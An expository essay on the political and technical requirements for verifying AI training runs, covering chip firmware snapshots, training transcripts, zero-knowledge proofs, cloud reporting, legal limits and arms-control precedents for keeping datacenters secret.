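# Political Requirements for Verifying AI Training: Confidentiality, Datacenter Secrecy, Low Cost and Resistance to State Cheating

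## How training can be monitored through chips, and what acceptance requires

Chip-based verification of AI training is a proposed way for governments to check that developers of large AI models follow agreed rules. Inspectors would examine the processors a developer uses to train its models, its records of that work, and the chain of sales through which it obtained the processors. Both domestic laws and treaties between rival states could rely on such checks. The technology is still young, and Barnett (2026) judged in *The Closing Window* that monitoring mechanisms still had to get beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Besides the engineering work, verification requires companies and states to let inspectors in, which they have reasons to refuse.

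### Training runs and the chips they need

Each AI model at issue consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A training run is the computation that produces the weights, which start out random. At each step, the program processes a batch of data, measures how far the model's output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run repeats this thousands or millions of times. Developers measure the total work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

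Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a single chip would need some 16,000 years to do the same work. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need about 58,000 H100s running constantly at peak speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main phase of training, which raises the number to at least 165,000.

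These chips also have to work together, because the weights of a large model do not fit into a single chip's memory. Each chip holds a slice of the weights and constantly exchanges results with the others during training. The main difference between an AI chip and a consumer graphics card is how fast it can communicate with other chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, compares the H100's communication speed of 900 gigabytes per second with 64 for the RTX 4090, a gaming card.

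The computing hardware used for training leaves a physical trace, unlike code and data, which anyone can copy onto a drive and carry off. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, list four properties that make computing power easier to govern: large installations are detectable by their size and power draw, suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, chips and their use can be counted, and a handful of firms dominate the steps of chip production.

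Finding the chips does not reveal what they are being used for. A training run that produces a medical assistant and one that produces a hacking tool may use the same hardware for the same number of weeks and differ only in code and data. Shavit compares this to the uranium problem of the early nuclear age, when the same centrifuges could make reactor fuel or bomb material depending on how long they ran and in what configuration. States responded with a treaty and an inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency. Shavit asks what an equivalent inspector would examine in a datacenter.

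### Shavit's design

The Prover is the party that must show it is following the rules, and the Verifier is the party that checks, terms taken from computer security. Shavit assumes that the Prover may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Refusing an inspection therefore counts against the Prover, as it would in a financial audit.

Shavit considers two settings. In the first, a government checks companies on its own soil, backed by fines, prosecutions and record-keeping duties. In the second, states check each other, and the Prover may be a government with its own intelligence services and power over the firms whose chips are being inspected. Nobody can fine a great power, so it stays in the arrangement for the assurance it gets in return. Shavit's precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen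 missiles in exchange for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

The rules could cover a training run's total compute, the content of its data, its settings, or the finished model's scores on agreed tests. For instance, a rule might forbid training a model beyond a certain score on a test of hacking ability once it has had more than a set amount of training in writing code. Shavit proposed interventions in three places to check compliance with any of these rules.

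Firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, would interrupt the chip's work at random moments and copy the part of the weights then in memory to the Prover's own storage. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew it could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The firmware would also compute a hash of this snapshot and store it where an inspector could later find it. The hash is a short fingerprint that commits the Prover to the weights without revealing anything about them.

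A slice of weights means little by itself, so the Prover would keep a training transcript for each run in the datacenter: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the full weights saved during training. The Verifier would at first receive only hashes of the transcript. Later, the two sides would repeat selected stretches of the training on a trusted cluster, a small isolated set of chips that both trust, to check whether the recorded steps lead to the snapshot. If they do, the transcript shows what the chip was doing, and the two sides can use the same cluster to test the transcript against the rules.

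None of this catches a Prover using chips that the Verifier doesn't know about, so the third intervention monitors the supply chain. Governments would track each AI chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips with small enough features. Inspectors would pick chips from the directory at random, confirm that the owner still had them, read the stored hashes and look for tampering. They would not need to check every chip, because one incriminating snapshot is enough to reveal a forbidden run. But the directory would have to be nearly complete. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. One percent of that, hidden and linked together, could repeat the Grok 4 training run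 in roughly three to six months.

Shavit presented this as a set of open problems, some of them large. He had no secure and efficient method for proving that a transcript is genuine, and researchers had already broken earlier schemes for a simpler version of the task. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modeling, and he saw no straightforward way for firmware to tell that work from training. Until somebody finds one, some chips must stay exempt, which leaves a serious gap because the guarantee covers only the chips that the Prover agrees to submit.

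His 2023 design is best read as the starting point for this work. Later researchers have kept his vocabulary and the basic logic of accounting for all large-scale computation, but they rely less on the chip itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checking: security features inside the chip, devices that intercept network traffic, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) moves observation to the cable that connects a whole cluster to the outside world.

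### What the parties would demand

Shavit names three practical requirements: limited cost, no high risk of leaking the Prover's proprietary information, and resistance to cheating, even by government hackers with sophisticated hardware, software and supply-chain attacks. He ranks the last as the most important. His design also leaves consumer devices alone. Each of these has its own supporters, as does the secrecy of the datacenter itself, which he mentions only in passing.

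The companies that would pay for verification care most about its cost. A developer in a close race will resist anything that slows its training runs or ties up its chips, and Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint as they already lobby against regulation. Governments that rely on those companies to stay ahead of a foreign rival would probably support them.

A company could stop cooperating sooner over leaks than over expense. A leading model's weights are the product itself, so a thief who copies them gets everything the training run produced. In the international setting, the weightier objection comes from security services. Baker and colleagues observe that avoiding leaks that create serious security risks has historically been politically crucial for international verification, and that avoiding leaks of trade secrets has mattered to a lesser extent. Confidentiality here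 means protecting company and state secrets. It is distinct from privacy, which protects people whose personal data is in training sets and user requests. Those people do not take part in the negotiation, but regulators and courts may object on their behalf.

If the system were easy to cheat, the honest parties would be the ones to leave. A state that limits its own AI development while a rival secretly continues weakens itself and still faces the danger it hoped to avert. Baker and colleagues give this as the reason agreements may depend on verification. Suspicion that the checks can be beaten could have the same effect as a proven method of beating them.

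Ordinary computer users, and legislators who answer to them, would reject a regime that monitored home computers. Enforcing rules on small-scale AI through hardware would require surveillance of personal computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". He sees the inability to police small-scale training as partly a virtue, because it limits what an authoritarian Verifier could do with the system. Heim and colleagues also want to exempt small-scale and non-AI computing, and warn that intrusive controls on compute could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

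Keeping datacenters secret and protecting models are separate requirements, and a scheme can satisfy one and fail the other. An inspector who never sees a model's weights may still learn where a military facility is, how many chips it holds and how its guards work. Defense ministries would refuse such inspections. Barnett points out that states may keep large numbers of AI chips at sensitive military sites and be unwilling to let anyone track them, while their rivals need assurance about those same sites. Shavit's partial remedy is to carry the sampled chips to a neutral location so that inspectors never enter the building, but this doesn't help if the site's existence is secret.

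### Whether dangerous models still need large training runs

The scheme assumes that the most dangerous models come from large training runs and that these runs need specialized chips. Researchers disputed this assumption even in 2023. According to Barnett, the scheme works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and any model developers can train below the compute threshold (the amount of computation at which the rules begin to apply) remains harmless.

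The premise that frontier training needs large numbers of chips has held up well. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers are still planning larger runs. Cursor, which makes coding tools, is training a model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute of its predecessor, and cites a datacenter with the equivalent of a million H100s. Methods for spreading a run over many small clusters are improving and could still undermine the premise. Shavit's design covers a run split across several sites as long as each site uses AI chips, but not clusters too small to monitor.

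The link between the size of a run and the danger of the resulting model is weaker. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That was the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, so the order would have missed most of the year's models from a leading developer. Inspectors could still find a run just below that threshold, since it would take a single H100 more than a million days. The difficulty is deciding where to set the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and at the fastest rate in about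 seven months. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, which will take longer to become outdated. But a low threshold also covers more and more routine work. Lee (2025) estimates in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could already complete over 20 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023.

Until about 2023, developers used most of their training compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift since then toward reinforcement learning, in which a pre-trained model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports an extreme case, in which this later phase used more compute than the base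 model's pre-training. In the much smaller experimental models of *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share of total compute for reinforcement learning rose with scale from about 20% to about 28%.

Reinforcement learning still changes weights on chips, so snapshots record it and a threshold can count it. But it makes the transcript harder to trust. One of Shavit's defenses against forgery requires the Prover to commit to its training data before the run begins, and he concedes that this does not obviously extend to reinforcement learning, which generates data during the run. Another defense requires every run to start from random weights that the Verifier can reproduce, so that nobody can pass off one long run as several short ones. But Composer 2.5, a later Cursor model, starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, so a complete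 transcript would need records from another company in another country.

Developers use their chips mostly for work other than the training runs that produce finished models. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12% and 23% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. An inspector who samples chips at random will therefore mostly find snapshots of minor work. Shavit's scheme needs a transcript for each of these too, because a portion of a model's weights does not by itself show whether it came from a large run or a small one. The figures also suggest that a competitor who learns which ideas worked could reproduce a frontier model for a fraction of what the original developer spent, using correspondingly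 less compute.

Heavy computation at the time of use is the strongest challenge to the premise. A model can now improve its answers without further training by reasoning at length or making many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustration in which a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass needs only 10²⁴ in a model that makes repeated attempts. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but can no longer serve as a regime on their own, and the evidence supports him. Barnett replies that if dangerous results require a great deal of such computation, it may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch. Chip-level monitoring could still help there, because a model in use also has its weights in memory and Shavit's firmware could take snapshots of them.

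That reply fails if a few chips are enough to run the model. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but the trained model can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. If someone copies the weights to such a cluster, inspections of large datacenters won't find that copy.

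## Checking training runs without revealing models, data or users

Verification could leak model weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 405 billion weights, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1, takes up about 810 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A Verifier that held every developer's weights would be a more tempting target than any single developer. Developers therefore have to worry about the Verifier's intentions and about foreign intelligence services, criminals and bribed inspectors who might steal the weights from it. Most designs try to avoid this problem by never giving the Verifier the secrets.

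### What developers have to protect

The weights are the most valuable item, but their size helps protect them, since a thief has to get hundreds of gigabytes out of a guarded building. Algorithms, which include the model's architecture, training settings and source code, are harder to protect because a competitor can profit from a detail that fits in one sentence. Shavit expects that developers may refuse to show a Verifier even their source code.

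Training data can include trade secrets and other people's information. In *Compute Monitoring*, a legal analysis in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) points out that datasets in fields such as health and finance often contain identifiable or confidential details. If inspectors also examine chips that run finished models, they could expose users' requests. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft of a verification system for rival states, proposes recording fingerprints of a datacenter's network traffic, which carries customers' data and business secrets.

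In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that future treaties may have to cover even that work. They describe a tradeoff between transparency and security, because the openness needed to show that a state is complying is thought to make it less safe. They consider this tradeoff the central political challenge for some agreements.

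### Committing to records, then checking them

Shavit's answer relies on hashes. Anyone can compute the hash of a file, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to find two files with the same hash. But if the hash is plain, a rival who suspects that a developer trained on a certain public dataset can confirm it by hashing that dataset and comparing the two hashes. Mixing a secret random number into the file before hashing prevents this.

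A training transcript is far too large to open in full every time someone wants to check part of it. The Prover can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing each batch of data separately, hashing those hashes in pairs, and repeating until a single hash remains. The Verifier needs only this final hash. The Prover can later show that a certain batch was in the record, while keeping the others secret, by supplying that batch and one neighboring hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes for a record of a million batches.

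The Verifier holds such hashes for every training transcript. When an inspector reads the hash of a weight snapshot from a chip, the Prover must identify the transcript that accounts for it. The Verifier then picks a few segments of that transcript, each running from one saved copy of the weights to the next. Because the Verifier already holds the hashes, the Prover cannot alter the segments after they are chosen.

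The Prover loads those segments, unencrypted, into the trusted cluster. The cluster hashes them and compares the results with the hashes that the Verifier holds, so a substituted file fails this check. The cluster then repeats the training from the saved weights *W*ᵢ, processing the recorded batches for *k* steps to produce its own version of the next saved copy, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the distance between this version and the recorded one, ‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖, is smaller than a tolerance ε. The tolerance is needed because small differences in how chips round numbers build up until even two honest repetitions drift apart. Finally, the cluster checks the transcript against the agreed rules, for example by searching the data for forbidden material or testing the finished model. Only the verdict on each check leaves the cluster.

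Even a "small" cluster would need about 80 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, to repeat even one training step of a 405-billion-weight model. The usual training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, or some 6.5 terabytes in total. Shavit admits that maintaining such clusters may be difficult. He suggests that the Prover could instead answer follow-up questions using its own chips. For example, it could supply extra copies of the weights from between two saved ones, which might be possible only if the run was genuine. The shared machine would then only have to check the answers.

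A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" can still leak one bit of secret data, because a malicious test program could return "pass" whenever a chosen bit is a one. Reading out 810 gigabytes of weights this way would take about 6.5 trillion tests, so the weights are safe, but eight tests would reveal how many layers the model has, as long as there are fewer than 256. The Prover will therefore want to read every test program beforehand. Shavit, however, wants Verifiers to keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its detection methods, so that cheaters cannot prepare for them. The parties would have to compromise, perhaps by limiting how many secret tests the Verifier may run.

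### What re-running a segment proves

The method of re-running segments comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. The developer who trained the model has a record of the weights saved during training, the settings and the order of the data, which a thief who copied the finished model lacks. To prove ownership, the developer produces this record, and a judge checks it by repeating parts of the training. The scheme works if someone who has only the final weights and the unordered dataset cannot invent a passing record with little computation. Researchers broke early schemes for this simpler task by inventing records that passed the original checks.

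Verification needs a stricter proof than a proof of ownership, which Shavit calls proof-of-training-transcript. The potential cheater is the party that trained the model, so it knows the true record and wants to pass off a false one, such as a transcript that leads to the same weights but leaves out the data on hacking. A government might also be willing to spend twice the cost of the training run to hide it, whereas forging a proof of ownership makes little sense if it costs more than training the model.

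Shavit judges such a protocol by two quantities, both measured in computing time. A protocol is *J*-efficient if the Verifier's check takes at most *J*. It is *F*-hard if no method that takes less than *F* can turn the true transcript into a substantially different one that the Verifier would accept with more than a set probability. A transcript is substantially different if it adds or removes more than a set number of data points, or changes the settings by more than a set amount. The protocol must also accept almost every honest transcript. To be useful, it needs *J* to be far below the computing time of the original run and *F* to be well above it.

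Shavit left open the problem of finding a protocol that provably meets this definition. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) still lists replaying saved weights among the methods that need little computation but give statistical rather than cryptographic guarantees. One weakness is the tolerance for rounding errors, since a forged segment passes if its result falls within that tolerance. Forcing every chip to add numbers in a fixed order would remove the need for the tolerance. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the resulting slowdown at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s.

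Another weakness is that a snapshot contains only one chip's slice of the weights, so a Prover might invent a different model that contains the same slice. Shavit's intuition, which he has not proved, is that this would be about as hard as forging a whole transcript, because the invented layers would have to feed the genuine slice the right inputs at every step while the model's error fell believably. For now, the Verifier's main advantage is that the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. That may deter a cautious government, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty with one that had a strong reason to cheat.

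### Who can be trusted to run the check

Both sides have a reason to sabotage the trusted cluster, the Prover so that it approves everything and the Verifier so that it keeps a copy of the Prover's data. Harack and colleagues develop the idea into a mutually verified datacenter, a neutral facility that can run computations on secret data using hardware and code that both sides have checked. It would work with simple, single-purpose verification devices in ordinary datacenters. The states in an agreement would often be both Prover and Verifier, so each would depend on the facility being trustworthy.

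The Oxford report concludes that states cannot yet verify rules on datacenter computation but could after about five years of serious effort. The conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that two rivals could never both trust a complex processor. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would accept, and according to the draft they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon, which adds no parts and is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. A manufacturer could hide such a change among the tens of billions of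 transistors in an AI chip.

The draft instead proposes that each side bring computers it trusts to a sealed environment inside the Prover's facility. The Verifier, which has already received hashes, names the records it wants to see. Both sides' machines process those records and cross-check the results, and the Prover's devices control what information leaves. The only parts both sides must trust are simple enough to take apart, such as optical components that let data travel in only one direction. This seems more realistic between the United States and China than a jointly trusted datacenter. A company dealing with its own government's regulator might accept the jointly trusted datacenter, which is simpler.

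A check will eventually fail even when the Prover is honest, because a mismatch can come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, as well as from cheating. The draft says that the parties must agree beforehand on a series of increasingly large disclosures that continues until they find the cause. An honest Prover may thus have to reveal more than whether the check passed. Someone could also trigger faults deliberately to leak information to the Verifier one bit at a time, so the draft proposes limiting how many faults the parties tolerate before they become suspicious.

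### Zero-knowledge proofs

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, presents the same design. It treats the sealed environment as plan A and zero-knowledge proofs as plan B, for use if they mature. Zero-knowledge proofs are attractive because they need no shared machine. The Prover computes a proof on its own hardware and sends it to the Verifier, who can check it on an ordinary computer, usually within seconds. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset and reveals nothing more about the model or the data.

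To build such a proof, the Prover rewrites the computation as a huge set of equations in a finite field, such as whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. It commits to every intermediate result, then shows that all the equations hold without going through them one by one. Much of the work in training is matrix multiplication, where each entry of the product is a sum of many terms. In a procedure called sumcheck, the Verifier tests a claim about such a sum by sending random numbers, and the Prover must reply with short formulas that are consistent with one another. A sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds, and the Verifier will almost certainly catch a Prover who started from a false total. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the Prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table fixed in advance.

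The Verifier needs little computation, but the Prover needs a great deal. Xia and colleagues cite zkLLM, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass, in which a 13-billion-parameter model processes a text once. Training also has to work backward through the model and update the weights. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, proves steps of a form of fine-tuning that leaves the main model fixed and trains a small add-on. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof took between 5,000 and 11,100 times as long as the step, depending on the length of the text.

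Even a thousandfold slowdown rules out proving every step of a frontier run. The Grok 4 run would have occupied 58,000 H100s for 100 days at peak speed. Proving all of it in the same time would take 58 million, almost three times as many as manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

Proofs are slow largely because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers in bulk, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits, which leaves the chips' fastest circuits idle. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues report that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one chip only because the software handles the layers one after another.

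Proofs about models in use are rapidly getting faster to generate. The company Attestable can prove the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens (word fragments) per second on a single H100 chip. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, and for a model more than twice the size, although the chip is newer. Proofs of training have improved less. The fastest fine-tuning system that Xia and colleagues list takes 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four chips.

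Researchers have therefore looked for ways to prove less. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies the finished model rather than the training process. The developer commits to the weights, an auditor chooses inputs, and the developer proves that the model performs on them as claimed. The proof's size and checking time do not depend on how long training took. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the main operations on a 512-token input take 131 seconds to prove and less than half a second to check. The method would suit a rule about what a model can do, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, though the auditor would have to make sure that the score did not understate the model's abilities. It would not help enforce a limit on training compute, because it gives no evidence of how the developer produced the weights.

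Another option is to give up some secrecy for speed. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the Prover commits to all the values inside the model as it produces an answer. The Verifier then follows a random path from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic at each point. This cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds and catches a Prover who has swapped in a substantially different model. But the Prover has to reveal the checked values, so the Verifier learns a little about the model each time. The method also covers only models in use, not training.

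Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to check training itself by sampling while keeping it secret. They argue that existing proof systems are slow because they rebuild the whole computation in a finite field. In their design, the chips train normally and publish hashes of intermediate results as they go. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own chips, and a proof program checks only that the values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the operations is correct. A device on the network cable independently records the traffic, since otherwise a developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a proof of concept is about 36 months away.

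Nobody has built this system, and its designers list 13 open problems. The first version would also exclude reinforcement learning, training across several datacenters, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Many frontier developers rely on at least one of these, so after the 36 months the system would cover only the simplest part of current practice. For the next few years, sealed machines are the more realistic option.

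A proof also covers only the exact statement the parties wrote down. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which a provider keeps the architecture and size of a large model but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller one, and the proof of correct operation still passes. A valid proof for a declared run also does not rule out an undeclared one. If the rule is a ban on frontier training, the Verifier may not need to examine individual runs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes testing a datacenter's work for a property that, it argues, ordinary model use naturally has but frontier training cannot. Developers could then keep serving customers without disclosing confidential information.

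### Reporting only the type and amount of computation

The least intrusive option is to detect and measure training runs without inspecting their contents. Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which already record each customer's usage for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these records, together with basic technical data about the hardware, probably let a provider distinguish a large training run from other work and estimate how much computation it used. The provider could report the run and its estimated computation to the government without seeing the customer's code, data or weights.

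Such reports would be enough to enforce a duty to register runs above a compute threshold, but they could not show which data a developer used or whether it ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues say providers cannot check these things today without direct access to the customer's code and data, though confidential computing might eventually let customers prove them. A customer could also split a run among several providers or disguise it as other work. The larger problem is that some leading developers own their datacenters or have exclusive deals with a provider. Heim and colleagues want the duty to also cover a company's internal use, but the company would then be reporting on itself, and the government would need another way to check.

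In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers. Providers would have had to report large training runs along with the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses. The proposal went beyond counting by covering models with capabilities that could aid malicious cyber activity, but it did not settle how anyone would determine whether a model had them.

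Lu argues that this difference matters under the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information, as long as the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The time of a training run and the amount of compute it used would probably qualify, since providers collect such figures anyway. But a court might apply a much stricter test to a law that made providers report whether a customer's model could help hackers, because that would force them to state an opinion. They would have to guess at the model's purpose and abilities, often without being able to read the encrypted data.

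An order to build a backdoor into encrypted services would also raise a free-speech objection. US courts have treated some computer code as protected speech, and Lu argues that a provider forced to write software that breaks its own encryption would be expressing a view it rejects, after promising its customers the opposite. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a general backdoor would fail this test, because it would expose every customer's data to find the few who train dangerous models, and those few could add their own encryption.

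Her case for reporting compute figures is stronger than her case against backdoors. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and some legal scholars put compelled backdoors in the second group. The best-known test, the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, ended without a final ruling because the FBI got into the phone by other means. The objection would also be weaker against firmware that stores only hashes, since a provider could install it and still keep its promise not to read customers' data. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective figures, and suggests chip features that could record how much compute a customer used and where, without exposing the customer's data. She accepts that having less information would limit what regulators can do.

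## Inspecting datacenters without exposing what they hold

Hashes and proofs can keep a model's weights, code and data hidden from the Verifier, but somebody still has to reach the machines and learns about the site by doing so.

A site's secrets are its location, size, internal layout, security staff and alarms, customers and any military work. Defense ministries guard these details closely because a rival could use them to choose a building to bomb, a substation to sabotage or an employee to bribe.

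### What outsiders can already see

The existence and rough size of a commercial AI datacenter are hard to hide. A building that draws a hundred megawatts needs a substation, rows of cooling units and backup generators, all of which show up in satellite images. In the United States the owner also leaves records such as building permits, air-pollution permits, power contracts and tax deals with local governments. Epoch AI combines such records with satellite images to estimate how much power the largest AI sites can use. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 140-megawatt site could run about 100,000 of them. Outsiders sometimes find equipment that is missing from the records. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed xAI's datacenter in Memphis from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permits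 for 15.

Photographs and permits don't show how the owner has wired together the chips inside, who rents them, or whether the chips are training a model or serving one. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as supplements to their six layers of checking, and consider them less robust than any of the layers. Government sites are also harder to assess this way than commercial ones. A cluster on a military base can share the base's power supply and may never appear in a public permit.

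Confirming the address and approximate size of a commercial datacenter reveals little, but the address of a military one may be the most sensitive fact about it.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

States negotiating arms control have faced this problem for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to limit weapons when doing so would save both sides money. They argue that an agreement has to meet two conflicting requirements. Monitoring must be good enough at catching cheaters that cheating isn't worthwhile, but what inspectors learn must not help their own government so much that it would rather attack or build up its forces than keep the agreement.

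In their model, one state can secretly invest in arms in each period, at a cost *k*, and succeeds with probability λ. The other state detects the investment with probability τ. If it relies only on its own intelligence services, a deal can hold when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*

The right side is what a cheater can expect to gain. *W* is the value of being newly armed, *V* is what the cheater gets if the other side catches and punishes it, and δ discounts the future. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose. *S* is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. The cheater loses this surplus if its attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and the other side detects the attempt. Solving for τ gives the least transparency that will deter cheating.

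Letting inspectors in raises τ, but it can also make breaking the deal more valuable to the inspecting state, which sets a maximum for τ. A deal is possible only if the minimum τ is below this maximum.

A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how inspections strict enough to deter cheating can reveal too much for the deal to survive. Suppose two rivals agree not to train models above a certain size. A state that breaks the rule gains 10 if nobody notices and loses 30 if inspectors find out. If they find a violation with probability *p*, cheating is no longer worthwhile when 30*p* exceeds 10(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 25%. Now suppose that keeping the deal is worth 6 to the inspecting state, and that using its inspectors' knowledge to sabotage the datacenter would be worth 40*p*, because inspectors who look harder also learn more. It will keep the deal only if *p* is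 at most 15%, so no level of inspection meets both conditions. If a better technique reduced the value of the leaked knowledge to 12*p*, that limit would rise to 50%, and any level between 25% and 50% would work, even though the inspectors would be no better at finding violations.

Coe and Vaynman prove that, in their model, if inspections leaked nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however fast a cheater could arm, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. This is a strong argument for investing in discreet inspection methods. But two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for AI. It assumes that a successful cheater immediately reveals itself, whereas a state that trained a forbidden AI model could keep quiet about it. It also assumes no false alarms, and checks on training records will produce some. An AI agreement would therefore probably need better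 monitoring than the formula suggests.

How much inspectors have to see also depends on what the rule limits. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, and only inspectors inside them could have noticed in time. A cap on the size of AI datacenters resembles the battleship limits, at least while large clusters remain conspicuous. A rule about a model's training data or abilities is closer to the aircraft case, because the evidence is inside the datacenter.

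*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) relates the problem to two features of a technology: how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspections need to be more intrusive, and when the technology is deeply integrated, those inspections expose more. Military and civilian uses of AI chips are hard to tell apart, and the chips are becoming more deeply integrated into both sectors.

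Shavit's scheme treats a Prover who turns inspectors away as probably guilty, but a state with no violation to hide may refuse because it fears what else inspectors will learn. Iraq repeatedly obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s, yet it had no banned weapons left by the time of the 2003 invasion. According to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam Hussein feared that inspections of his palaces and security service would help the United States overthrow him. He had reason to fear this, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took his resistance as proof of a weapons program.

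The British Admiralty opposed inspections in the early 1930s because they would show how low the country's stocks of war material had fallen, which might have led France to doubt British promises of protection. A government that has boasted about its computing power could similarly refuse AI inspectors to avoid revealing that it has less than it claimed.

### How inspectors have worked around secrets

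The United States and the Soviet Union found a way to count warheads without showing each other how they built them. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*, the host could uncover the front of a missile out of the inspectors' sight while they watched or sealed the exits. The host could then put covers over the warheads. Inspectors had the right to look at these covers beforehand and to measure any hard ones. They could then view the missile for up to 15 minutes, from a spot within five meters of it that their escort chose. They were there only to confirm that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty attributed to its type.

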